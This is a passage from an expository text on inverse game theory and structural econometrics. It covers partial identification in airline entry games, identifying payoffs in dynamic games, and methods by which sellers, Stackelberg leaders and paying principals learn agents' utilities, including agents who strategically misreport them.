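| **Both above 1/2** | Both firms enter | 25% |
| **Only firm 1's above 1/2** | Firm 1 enters alone | 25% |
| **Only firm 2's above 1/2** | Firm 2 enters alone | 25% |
| **Both below 1/2** | Either firm enters alone | 25% |

In the last row, each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out. (This version leaves out the mixed equilibrium.) Suppose firm 1 is always the one that enters in these markets. The analyst then sees firm 1 alone in 50% of all markets, firm 2 alone in 25% and both in 25%. But the same shares would arise if $\theta_1$ were 1/4, $\theta_2$ were 2/3 and firm 2 were always the one that enters in the last row. Every value of $\theta_1$ between 1/4 and 1/2 fits the shares, with a matching $\theta_2$ between 1/2 and 2/3.

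Tamer calls such a model *incomplete*, as distinct from *incoherent*, because it allows several outcomes without predicting which will occur. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how earlier economists avoided the problem. Some assumed a rule for choosing the equilibrium, such as that the more profitable firm moves first. Others predicted only the number of firms, which is always one in the last three rows. The choice of rule can affect the estimates considerably, and the data may not show which rule is right.

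A strong exclusion restriction solves the problem without a rule. Suppose some towns pay firm 1 such a large subsidy that it always enters. Firm 2 then faces an ordinary decision instead of a game, and enters when $\varepsilon_2$ is at least $\theta_2$. If it enters half of these markets, $\theta_2$ must be 1/2. The analyst can find $\theta_1$ in the same way from markets where firm 2 always enters. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, prove a general result of this kind for two firms with linear profits. The excluded variable has to take arbitrarily extreme values, so economists call the method *identification at infinity*. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, also use it. In practice, few markets are so extreme, and those few may differ from the others in ways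 the analyst can't see.

### What airlines' routes reveal

With real data, Ciliberto and Tamer use bounds instead of relying on extreme markets. For any trial parameters, they calculate how often a given outcome would be the only equilibrium and how often it would be one of the equilibria. The observed frequency must lie between these two numbers. In the example above, with both parameters at 1/2, firm 1 should be alone in 25% to 50% of markets. They keep all parameters that satisfy these bounds for every outcome, so they don't need to assume anything about how the airlines end up in one equilibrium instead of another.

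They studied 2,742 airport pairs in the United States in the second quarter of 2001. Two variables affected each airline's own profit but not its rivals'. One was the airline's *presence*, the share of routes it served from the airports at each end. The other was a measure of cost, based on the detour through the airline's nearest hub. The table shows how much each carrier's entry changes its rivals' profits, on a scale set by the assumed spread of the part of profits that the analyst can't see:

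| Carrier that enters | Effect on rivals (95% confidence region) |
|---|---|
| **American** | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| **Delta** | −10.0 to −8.6 |
| **United** | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| **Southwest** | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| **Small low-cost carriers** | −19.6 to −14.6 |

With these differences between carriers, even the number of firms was not unique in 52% of markets, so predicting only that number would no longer have avoided the problem. Assuming that all carriers have the same effect also distorted other estimates. The estimated effect of a route's length was between 4.4 and 7.0 under that assumption and between 0.1 and 1.0 without it.

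The intervals are fairly narrow, but they rest on linear profits, normally distributed noise and the two exclusion restrictions. One of these restrictions looks wrong. Ciliberto and Tamer dropped it in a second version of the model, which lets an airline's presence affect its rivals and keeps only the cost measure as an exclusion restriction. They estimated that a larger presence by American, Delta, United or Southwest hurts rivals. The fit is also modest, since the first version's predictions included the observed outcome in only a third of markets, even though it often predicted several equilibria and only one had to match.

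Ciliberto and Tamer used the second version to forecast the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Dallas Love airport. Across all the parameters they had kept, the model predicted that the share of the airport's 93 routes that no airline served would fall by 62 to 65 percentage points. Two other versions of the model widened the range to 57 to 74 points. They worried that the predicted effect was too large, although Southwest had already started offering connecting flights to 43 more cities after a partial repeal in 2006. The forecast also treats each airline's network as fixed, which is doubtful for such a large change.

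The bounds use all the available information when there are two firms and no mixed strategies, but *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* notes that with more firms they can keep parameters that a full analysis would exclude. *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (2026) shows how to approximate the exact set of parameters with linear programs in a two-firm game that allows mixed strategies. *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, 2020) models prices as well as entry, and finds that ignoring how airlines choose their markets biases estimates of how demand responds to prices.

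### Markets with a future

An airline deciding whether to open a route considers both today's profit and how the route will affect its position next year. The analyst sees only the airline's choices, which combine the two. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, ask which changes in the game can separate them. They assume that firms' choices are noisy, as in the logit model, and that the analyst knows how much the firms discount the future.

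Suppose an airline values next year's profits at 0.9 of this year's, and opening a route raises the chance of a busy market next year by 20 percentage points. A second, otherwise identical airline gets an extra 10 in every year that starts with a busy market, but pays the expected discounted value of that bonus a year in advance. Opening the route brings the second airline an extra $0.9\times0.2\times10=1.8$ in expected future value and costs it an extra 1.8 today, so it behaves exactly like the first, whatever its rivals do.

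A change in the *transition law*, which governs how today's actions affect tomorrow's market, can distinguish the two airlines. If, after the change, opening the route raises the chance of a busy market by only 10 points, the second airline still pays the extra 1.8 but gains only 0.9, so it becomes less willing to open the route than the first. A subsidy that doesn't change the transition law can't distinguish them, even if it changes how the rivals behave.

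The analyst also needs changes in the rivals' *policy*, the rule for how often they take each action in each state of the market. As with the driver and the officer, a single policy reveals only an average over the rivals' actions. Suppose the market has $M$ states, and that describing how the rivals' actions affect the firm's profit takes $K$ parameters for each state and each of the firm's own actions. Liu and Lin prove that the analyst must see at least

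$$\left\lceil\frac{MK-1}{M-1}\right\rceil$$

different policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. Changes in the transition law can't make up for a missing policy.

With two states and one rival who either enters or stays out, this gives three policies, and the analyst also needs two transition laws. With five such rivals and at least 32 states, the analyst needs 33 policies if the rivals' effects can combine in any way, but only 7 if the effects add up. Applied researchers often reduce the number of unknowns further by assuming they know the payoff from staying out, which *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) calls a strong restriction.

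Even with enough policies, an estimate may be too imprecise to be useful if the policies are nearly the same. A rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three periods has three different policies, but the analyst would need an enormous amount of data to learn anything from them. If the policies vary a tenth as much, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data when the rivals' effects add up, and about ten thousand times as much when the effect of one rival depends on whether another is present. The second figure is larger because the rivals randomise independently, so their joint effect shows up only through the product of the changes in their policies. If both probabilities change by 0.1, the product is 0.01. Adding new transition laws does not remove this problem, however many are added.

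Liu and Lin examined whether data on American and Southwest from 2016 to 2019 varied enough to identify payoffs. They used 2,204 quarterly observations of 241 routes on which both airlines appear, divided into six groups by period and distance. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so the data show little about what American does when Southwest is absent. Five dimensions of American's payoffs, not counting the overall level, remained completely undetermined.

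Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American had a confidence interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale. American's observed behaviour spans only 8.9 units, roughly the distance between entering 1% and 99% of the time. Narrowing the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much information. A model in which American ignores Southwest also fitted the data.

Some of the apparent variation may not be usable either. Liu and Lin tried five ways of dividing up the data, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour differed between groups by no more than chance would produce. In the other two it differed by more, but the groups may contain different kinds of routes. If American's payoffs also differ between those routes, comparing the groups has the same problem as comparing the driver in summer and winter.

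This is compatible with the narrow interval that Ciliberto and Tamer found for Southwest's effect on its rivals. Southwest served only a quarter of the markets in their data, so they had many more markets without it to compare. They also assumed much more about the form of profits and treated entry as a one-time decision, and at least some of their precision comes from those assumptions.

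## Learning utilities by intervening

An observer who can set prices, payments or an opponent's moves can use each response to decide what to try next, instead of waiting for a new law or subsidy. Those changes may take years to arrive, and may then be too small or affect the wrong player.

### Sellers who set the prices

Earlier, two purchases showed that a unit of bread was worth between one and two units of cheese to a buyer with linear utility, so a forecaster could not tell what the buyer would choose at price ratios in between. A seller can find out by charging 1.5 times as much for bread as for cheese. If the buyer takes bread first, the ratio of values is between 1.5 and 2, and otherwise it is between 1 and 1.5. Ten prices, each set at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

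*Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) extends this to many goods. The buyer spends a fixed budget on at most one unit of each good, and no price can exceed 1. The seller starts by charging 1 for everything, then lowers the price of one unsold good at a time until the buyer takes it. Suppose the buyer values bread at 0.8 and cheese at 0.5, and has a budget of 1. At the top prices the buyer takes only bread. The buyer switches to cheese when its price falls below 0.625, so the seller learns that cheese is worth 0.625 times as much as bread. If the values come from a known grid, the number of prices the seller has to try is proportional to the number of goods. If the buyer likes some goods enough to buy them at any permitted price, the seller can't always learn their values, but doesn't need them to maximise profit.

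These purchases reveal only the ratios between the buyer's values. Zhang and Conitzer (2020), in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, study a buyer who weighs goods directly against money, so the seller can learn the values themselves. The buyer wants at most $k$ goods and takes those with the largest value minus price, as long as the difference isn't negative. If there is a single good whose value is a whole number up to 1,000, the seller can find that value in about ten steps by halving the range each time.

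With many goods and a buyer who wants only one, halving every range at once works badly, since each purchase may reveal something about only one good. Zhang and Conitzer's seller first finds the value of one reference good, then prices it so that buying it always leaves the buyer slightly better off. The seller prices the other goods near the top of their possible ranges. With 100 goods still to learn, each price is about 5% of the way down from the top. If the buyer takes the reference good, all the other ranges shrink by 5%. If the buyer takes another good, its value must be in the top 5% of its range. Either way the seller learns about the same amount. With $n$ goods and values up to $W$, the number of prices is roughly

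$$\frac{n\log W}{k\log(n/k)}+\frac nk$$

when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. For 100 goods, values up to 1,000 and a buyer who wants one good, this is about 250, compared with about 1,000 for separate searches. Neither term can be improved, apart from smaller corrections.

A learner who sees purchases at random prices needs a number of observations at least proportional to $n/\epsilon$ to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$, and the forecasts are reliable only for prices from the same distribution. That can be good enough, as in Zhang and Conitzer's simulations, where 500 purchases at random prices brought the error rate below 10% in every case, including one with 100 goods. But a learner who sets the prices learns the exact values, which predict the buyer's choices at any prices.

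### Leaders who commit to a strategy

The observer may be one of the players in the game. A *Stackelberg game* has a leader, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, who sees the commitment and responds. Suppose the officer announces a rate of checks and keeps to it. The driver speeds when the rate is 10% and obeys the limit when it is 30%. The officer can then test rates between these, halving the range each time, and soon finds that the driver switches at 20%.

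The officer now knows that $c=-4r$ and that $r$ is positive, since a driver with the opposite preferences would obey at low check rates and speed at high ones. The equilibrium record was consistent with either sign of $r$. The officer still does not know the scale of the driver's utilities.

Knowing this helps the officer, who averages 0 in the Nash equilibrium. If the officer checks slightly less than a fifth of the time, the driver speeds every day, and the officer earns almost $3\times\frac15=0.6$ a day from catching speeders. The most a leader can earn by committing to one strategy is called the *Stackelberg value*.

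In larger games, the follower's best responses divide the leader's mixed strategies into regions, one for each of the follower's actions. The leader sees only which region a trial strategy falls in, and the most profitable region may be tiny. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) and Peng and colleagues (2019) studied how the leader can search for it. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of trials needed is a high-degree polynomial in the size of the game and can be exponential in the worst case.

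Wu and colleagues show that followers who make mistakes are easier to learn from. They assume the follower chooses according to the logit model with a known precision. If the precision is 1, the driver speeds 73% of the time when the officer never checks and 1.8% of the time when the officer always does. The log odds of speeding are then 1 and −4, which are exactly $r$ and $c$. A perfectly rational driver would have revealed only the signs of $r$ and $c$. In general, a leader with $m$ actions needs to try only $m$ strategies, however many actions the follower has.

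That assumes the leader sees the follower's probabilities. A leader who sees only single choices has to estimate them, and the number of observations needed grows with $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability of the follower's rarest action. With a precision of 10, a driver who faced constant checks would speed with probability $e^{-40}$, or almost never. Wu and colleagues suggest mixing other actions into a strategy that keeps producing the same response. If the officer checked only a quarter of the time, this driver would speed on about 8% of days. In simulations this helped, but less so as followers became even more precise. Very erratic followers also slowed the learning, so a moderate amount of noise is best.

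Mistakes can also matter for what the leader should do. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower's action 1 | Follower's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's action 1** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader's action 2** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A rational follower always takes action 2, so the leader should also take action 2 and earn 1.1. But if the follower chooses by the logit formula with a precision of 7.6, a figure Wu and colleagues cite from experiments with people, the follower takes action 1 about 32% of the time. On average, the leader then loses about 31 by taking action 2 and earns about 32 by taking action 1. These figures assume that the logit formula and its precision are right, and the earlier doubts about both still apply.

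### Followers who learn from experience

Many followers never see a commitment and have to learn from repeated play. If the leader uses the same strategy every round, a no-regret follower must eventually play a best response to it almost all the time. A leader who knows the follower's utilities can therefore earn close to the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a leader who doesn't know those utilities has no method for learning them during play that works against every no-regret follower.

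Their proof uses two possible followers. With one of its parameters set to 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Leader plays, follower plays | Leader | First follower | Second follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top, Left** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Top, Right** | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Bottom, Left** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom, Right** | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The first follower always prefers Right, so the leader does best by always playing Bottom, which earns 0.1. The second follower prefers Left against Top and Right against Bottom. Here the leader should play Top slightly more than half the time, so that the follower prefers Left and the leader earns almost 0.5.

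Now suppose the second follower starts by playing Right every round, just as the first would. A leader whose method works against the first follower must respond by playing Bottom almost always. Right is then the best single action for the second follower too, so this follower has no regret, and the leader keeps getting only 0.1. To tell the two followers apart, the leader would have to play Top for a large share of the rounds, which would cause a lasting loss against the first follower. If the leader plays Top too often, the second follower switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, so its regret stays low whatever the leader does. The result holds even if the leader knows that these are the only two possible followers.

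The problem can become solvable again if the leader knows more about how the follower learns. If the follower has two actions and always shifts towards the better response to the leader's last move, the leader can again search by halving. If the leader knows the follower's exact update rule and step sizes, it can learn something about the follower's payoffs from each change in the follower's strategy. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar recommend that the leader keep a safety margin once its estimates are good enough. If an officer checks exactly a fifth of the time, the driver is indifferent between speeding and obeying, so might obey. Checking 19% of the time earns the officer 0.57 instead of 0.6, but gives the driver a definite reason to speed.

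### Why binary search fails on agents with memory

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the observer is a *principal* who watches the agents play and can pay them and send them signals, but doesn't take part in the game. The agents can use any learning algorithm whose total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt T$ for some constant $C$.

Suppose a single agent chooses between two actions, A and B. Only the difference between the two utilities affects its behaviour, so we can shift both to make their average zero. Suppose the shifted utilities are 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. The obvious way to find the gap of 0.5 is to vary the payment for B and see when the agent switches to it.

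Suppose the agent always takes the action that would have earned the most so far. For 100 rounds, the principal offers 1 per round for taking B. By the end, B has a total of 75 and A has 25. The principal then cuts the offer to 0.2, which makes A better by 0.3 a round. The agent still keeps taking B for about 167 rounds, until A's total catches up. A principal who watched for only 100 of those rounds would conclude that the gap is less than 0.2.

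The no-regret assumption allows this behaviour. In the first 100 rounds the agent earned 50 more than it would have earned from A, so its regret about A was −50. For the next 167 rounds it can earn 0.3 a round less than it would have from A before its regret becomes positive, and until then the assumption doesn't restrict what it does.

### Payments that mirror the utilities

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the principal learn too. The agent has $m$ actions, whose utilities $u$ are between −1 and 1 and sum to zero. Each round, the principal offers a payment for every action but pays only for the one the agent takes. The offers $p$ are between 0 and 2 and sum to $m$. The principal acts as if playing a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximise the sum of its utility and payment, and the principal tries to minimise that sum.

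If the principal offers $p=\mathbf 1-u$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones, every action is worth 1 to the agent. With any other offer, some action is worth more than 1, because the average of $u_a+p_a$ over all actions is always 1. So $\mathbf 1-u$ is the principal's only optimal strategy. For the agent above, the principal offers 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B.

The principal doesn't know $u$, but can approach this strategy by a simple rule. If the agent plays the mixed strategy $x^t$ in round $t$, the next offers are

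$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl[p^t-\eta\,x^t\bigr],\qquad \eta=\sqrt{m/T},$$

where $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted offers. The rule lowers the payment for whatever the agent has just done and raises the others. It requires only the agent's behaviour, since $x^t$ is the slope of the agent's total reward in the payments.

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the principal lowers the offer for the action taken by about 0.007 each round and raises the other offer by the same amount. Both offers start at 1, so A is worth 1.25 and B 0.75, and the agent takes A. After 35 rounds the offers are 0.75 and 1.25, and the actions are equally good. But A has built up a lead by then, so the agent keeps taking it for about another 35 rounds, until the offers are 0.5 and 1.5. The agent then takes B for about 71 rounds, which brings both offers back to 1, and the cycle starts again. The offers never settle,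 but they average 0.75 and 1.25. The principal reverses the signs of these averages to get −0.75 and −1.25, which are the true utilities minus 1, with the correct gap of 0.5.

The proof for an arbitrary no-regret agent combines two regret bounds. Let $\bar p$ be the average offers and $V$ the agent's average reward, including payments. The principal could have offered $\mathbf 1-u$ throughout and held the agent to exactly 1. The principal's rule has a total regret $R_0$ of order $\sqrt{mT}$, so

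$$V\ \le\ 1+\frac{R_0}{T}.$$

The agent's regret is also low, so no single action would have earned much more than $V$. For every action $a$,

$$u_a+\bar p_a\ \le\ V+\frac{C}{\sqrt T}\ \le\ 1+\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{R_0}{T}+\frac{C}{\sqrt T}.$$

The left-hand sides average exactly 1. If none of them is above 1 by more than $\kappa$, none can be below 1 by more than $(m-1)\kappa$. The average offers are therefore close to $\mathbf 1-u$, and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of

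$$\frac{m^3+C^2m^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

rounds. The argument never uses what the agent does in any particular round, so the agent's memory does no harm.

### Several agents

With more than one agent, the principal learns each agent's utilities against one combination of the others' actions at a time. In each of these phases, the principal keeps the other agents' actions fixed by paying each of them 2 for playing a recommended action. Utilities are between 0 and 1, so an agent loses at least 1 each time it disobeys, and no-regret agents will rarely disobey.

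To learn the driver's utilities, the principal first pays the officer to rest and runs the single-agent rule on the driver, then pays the officer to check and runs the rule again. Dividing the driver's utilities by 5 makes them span a range of 1. On this scale, the average offers for Speed and Obey approach 0.9 and 1.1 while the officer rests, and 1.4 and 0.6 while the officer checks. The gain from speeding is therefore 0.2 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. Multiplying by 5 gives $r=1$ and $c=-4$. As with the fine of known size, the principal learns the scale of $r$ and $c$ as well as their ratio.

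The memory problem returns when the principal moves from one phase to the next, because an officer who earned a lot during the driver's phases could start the next phase with large negative regret and behave arbitrarily for a long time. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the principal send every agent a private signal in each round. The signal is either a recommended action or, for the agent whose utilities the principal is currently learning, a special symbol. They assume that each agent has low regret separately for each signal, so gains from following recommendations can't offset regret from erratic play under the special symbol.

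Even with payments, the principal can learn the game only up to strategic equivalence, so a driver's dislike of patrols stays hidden.

### How many rounds it takes

Let $n$ be the number of agents, $m$ the largest number of actions any of them has, and $M$ the number of combinations of actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{n\,m^3M^3+n^4m^4M^2C^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

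rounds. This is polynomial in $M$, but $M$ itself grows exponentially with the number of agents. For the 20 drivers choosing between two roads, $M$ is about a million.

Any algorithm would need many of these rounds. If the agents always take definite actions, the principal sees one of $M$ combinations per round, which gives at most $\log_2 M$ bits of information, or 20 bits for the 20 drivers. If each of the roughly 10 million relevant payoff differences can take any of 11 values, describing the game takes about 36 million bits, so learning it takes at least 1.8 million rounds, or about 5,000 years at one round a day. This calculation assumes that every combination of choices could have its own payoff. There is far less to learn in the earlier version of the road game, where each driver has only 40 parameters, but the algorithm doesn't take advantage of that.

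Another lower bound comes from the mistakes that the regret bound allows. An agent could act on utilities that are wrong by up to $\epsilon$ and still satisfy the regret bound if $\epsilon\le C/(2\sqrt T)$. The principal could not tell this agent from one who really had those utilities. Learning the utilities to within $\epsilon$ therefore takes at least $C^2/(4\epsilon^2)$ rounds, which is 2,500 for $C=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$.

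The principal can't always keep the total payment small, either. Suppose the other agents' payoffs depend on how they play only when one extra agent takes an action it dislikes. The principal then has to pay the extra agent in every round that reveals anything about the others, so the total payment is at least proportional to the number of rounds needed to learn about them.

The guarantees also depend on four assumptions. The principal must see what the agents do, know a bound on their utilities, and know a bound on their regret so that it can choose the length of each phase. A dollar paid must also be worth a known, fixed amount of utility to each agent. This last assumption is reasonable for firms and bidding programs, but less so for a driver who would feel insulted by an offer of money to obey the law.

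### Steering

Zhang and colleagues want to apply this to *steering*, in which the principal uses signals and payments to bring about an outcome it prefers. Suppose a city wants the driver to obey every day. It could pay the driver 1 a day to obey while the officer rests. It would spend less by having the officer check on a random fifth of days. The driver then gains nothing by speeding, and the city only has to pay the officer 1 for each check of an obedient driver, an average of 0.2 a day. A city that overestimated the driver's dislike of fines would order too few checks, and the driver would speed.

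This plan is a *correlated equilibrium with payments*, in which the principal recommends actions and promises payments that make everyone willing to follow the recommendations. A principal who knows the utilities can find the best plan by linear programming. For one who doesn't, Zhang and colleagues propose learning the game first, then computing the best plan for the estimated game and adding a small bonus for following recommendations to cover the estimation error. The principal's average result, after subtracting payments, then approaches that of the best plan, with a shortfall that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. They also prove that, with some no-regret agents, even a principal who knows the game exactly can't do better than the best plan in the long run.

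### Faster tests and games with several stages

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, return to binary search and make it work by giving the agents a new signal, or *context*, for every test. They assume that an agent who sees a new context starts learning from scratch, so earlier payments can't distort the result.

For the agent with utilities 0.25 and −0.25, the principal at first knows only that B is worse than A by between 0 and 1. It tests two payments for B, 0.25 and 0.75, each in its own context. For $C=1$, each test lasts 256 rounds. At 0.25 the agent mostly takes A, and at 0.75 it mostly takes B. Allowing for the agent's regret, the principal concludes that the gap is between 0.17 and 0.83, and repeats the procedure on this smaller range. A single test could be inconclusive if the payment were close to the gap, because the agent would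 be almost indifferent, but two well-separated payments can't both be that close.

Later tests take longer because they must detect smaller differences, and the last few account for most of the rounds. Learning one agent's utilities takes on the order of $mC^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds in total, compared with $(m^3+C^2m^2)/\epsilon^2$ for the zero-sum method. Learning those of several agents takes on the order of $Mn^3C^2/\epsilon^2$. This is a large improvement, but for the 20 drivers and an accuracy of 0.05 the formula still gives more than three trillion rounds, even with $C=1$ and ignoring constants. The method also relies more heavily on contexts, which Zhang and colleagues' single-agent rule doesn't need. A program may well keep separate records for separate contexts, but a person won't forget earlier payments just because the context has changed.

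Yorulmaz and Başar also cover games with several stages, such as poker, in which the principal sees only the path that play took, not what the players would have done elsewhere in the game. The principal therefore pays the players to follow a reference plan everywhere except at one decision, and tests payments for a single action there. Decisions that the players rarely reach take many rounds to learn about. In the upper bound, the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability of reaching a decision. The number of tests can also be huge, because the principal needs them for every complete plan the players could follow.

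The steering method alternates between learning utilities and steering, and updates its recommendations as the estimates improve. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall from the best correlated equilibrium shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/4}$ and average payments shrink roughly like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound on payments takes about 256 times as many rounds. In simulations of a stag hunt, the players began to follow the recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations took longer to converge on both players hunting stag. In a simplified two-player poker game, the shortfall, the disobedience and the payments all fell after an initial period.

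Because the payments shrink to zero over time, this method can only steer players towards outcomes that are already equilibria. The driver and officer game has only one equilibrium, in which the driver speeds a quarter of the time, so a city that wanted the driver never to speed would have to keep paying 0.2 a day.

### Agents who foresee how the answers will be used

Everyone in these models responds to current or past conditions without considering how the observer will use those responses. A driver who knows that the officer is looking for the switching point has a reason to fake it. Suppose the driver obeys whenever the officer checks more than 10% of the time. The officer concludes that 10% is the limit and settles just below it. The driver then speeds every day and averages about 0.5 instead of about 0, while the officer gets 0.3 instead of 0.6. The driver loses by pretending only while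 the officer is testing rates between 10% and 20%. If the tests are a small share of all days, the driver's average regret still goes to zero. The second follower in Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's proof uses the same freedom.

With payments, the no-regret assumption excludes such large lies, but it is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose the agent with a true gap of 0.5 wants the principal to believe that the gap is 0.9. It takes A until the offers reach 0.55 and 1.45, then alternates between the two actions, which keeps the offers there. A is now worth 0.8 and B is worth 1.2, so the agent averages 1 a round. An honest agent also averages 1, because the principal's rule makes all actions equally good on average, so the agent loses nothing by lying. If the principal later wants B and offers the estimated gap, the agent collects 0.9 a round for taking B, which it would have done for slightly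 more than 0.5.

This agent does have regret, because always taking B would have earned 1.2 at the same offers. But regret is calculated with the offers held fixed, and the principal would have cut the offer for B if the agent had always taken it. So an agent that understands the principal's rule can have high regret without making a mistake. The no-regret assumption suits a bidding program that only compares its results with past prices, but it is much less suitable for a firm that knows about the method.

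Sellers face the same problem. Amin and colleagues cite a result by Cummings, Echenique and Wierman that a seller can't learn anything from buyers who choose strategically to mislead it, unless it can assume that a buyer's utility is a sum of separate terms for each good. Agents can also have good reason to hide what they want. Hartline explains that a leader can sometimes push followers with vanishing ordinary regret into giving up more than the Stackelberg value, but can't do this to followers with vanishing swap regret.

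One remedy is to limit how the observer uses the answers. Zhang and Conitzer note that a buyer might feign low values to get a low final price. If the seller commits to VCG pricing, which charges each buyer for the loss their purchase causes the other buyers, answering every question truthfully is an equilibrium. However, the seller can then no longer set whatever final price the answers would support.
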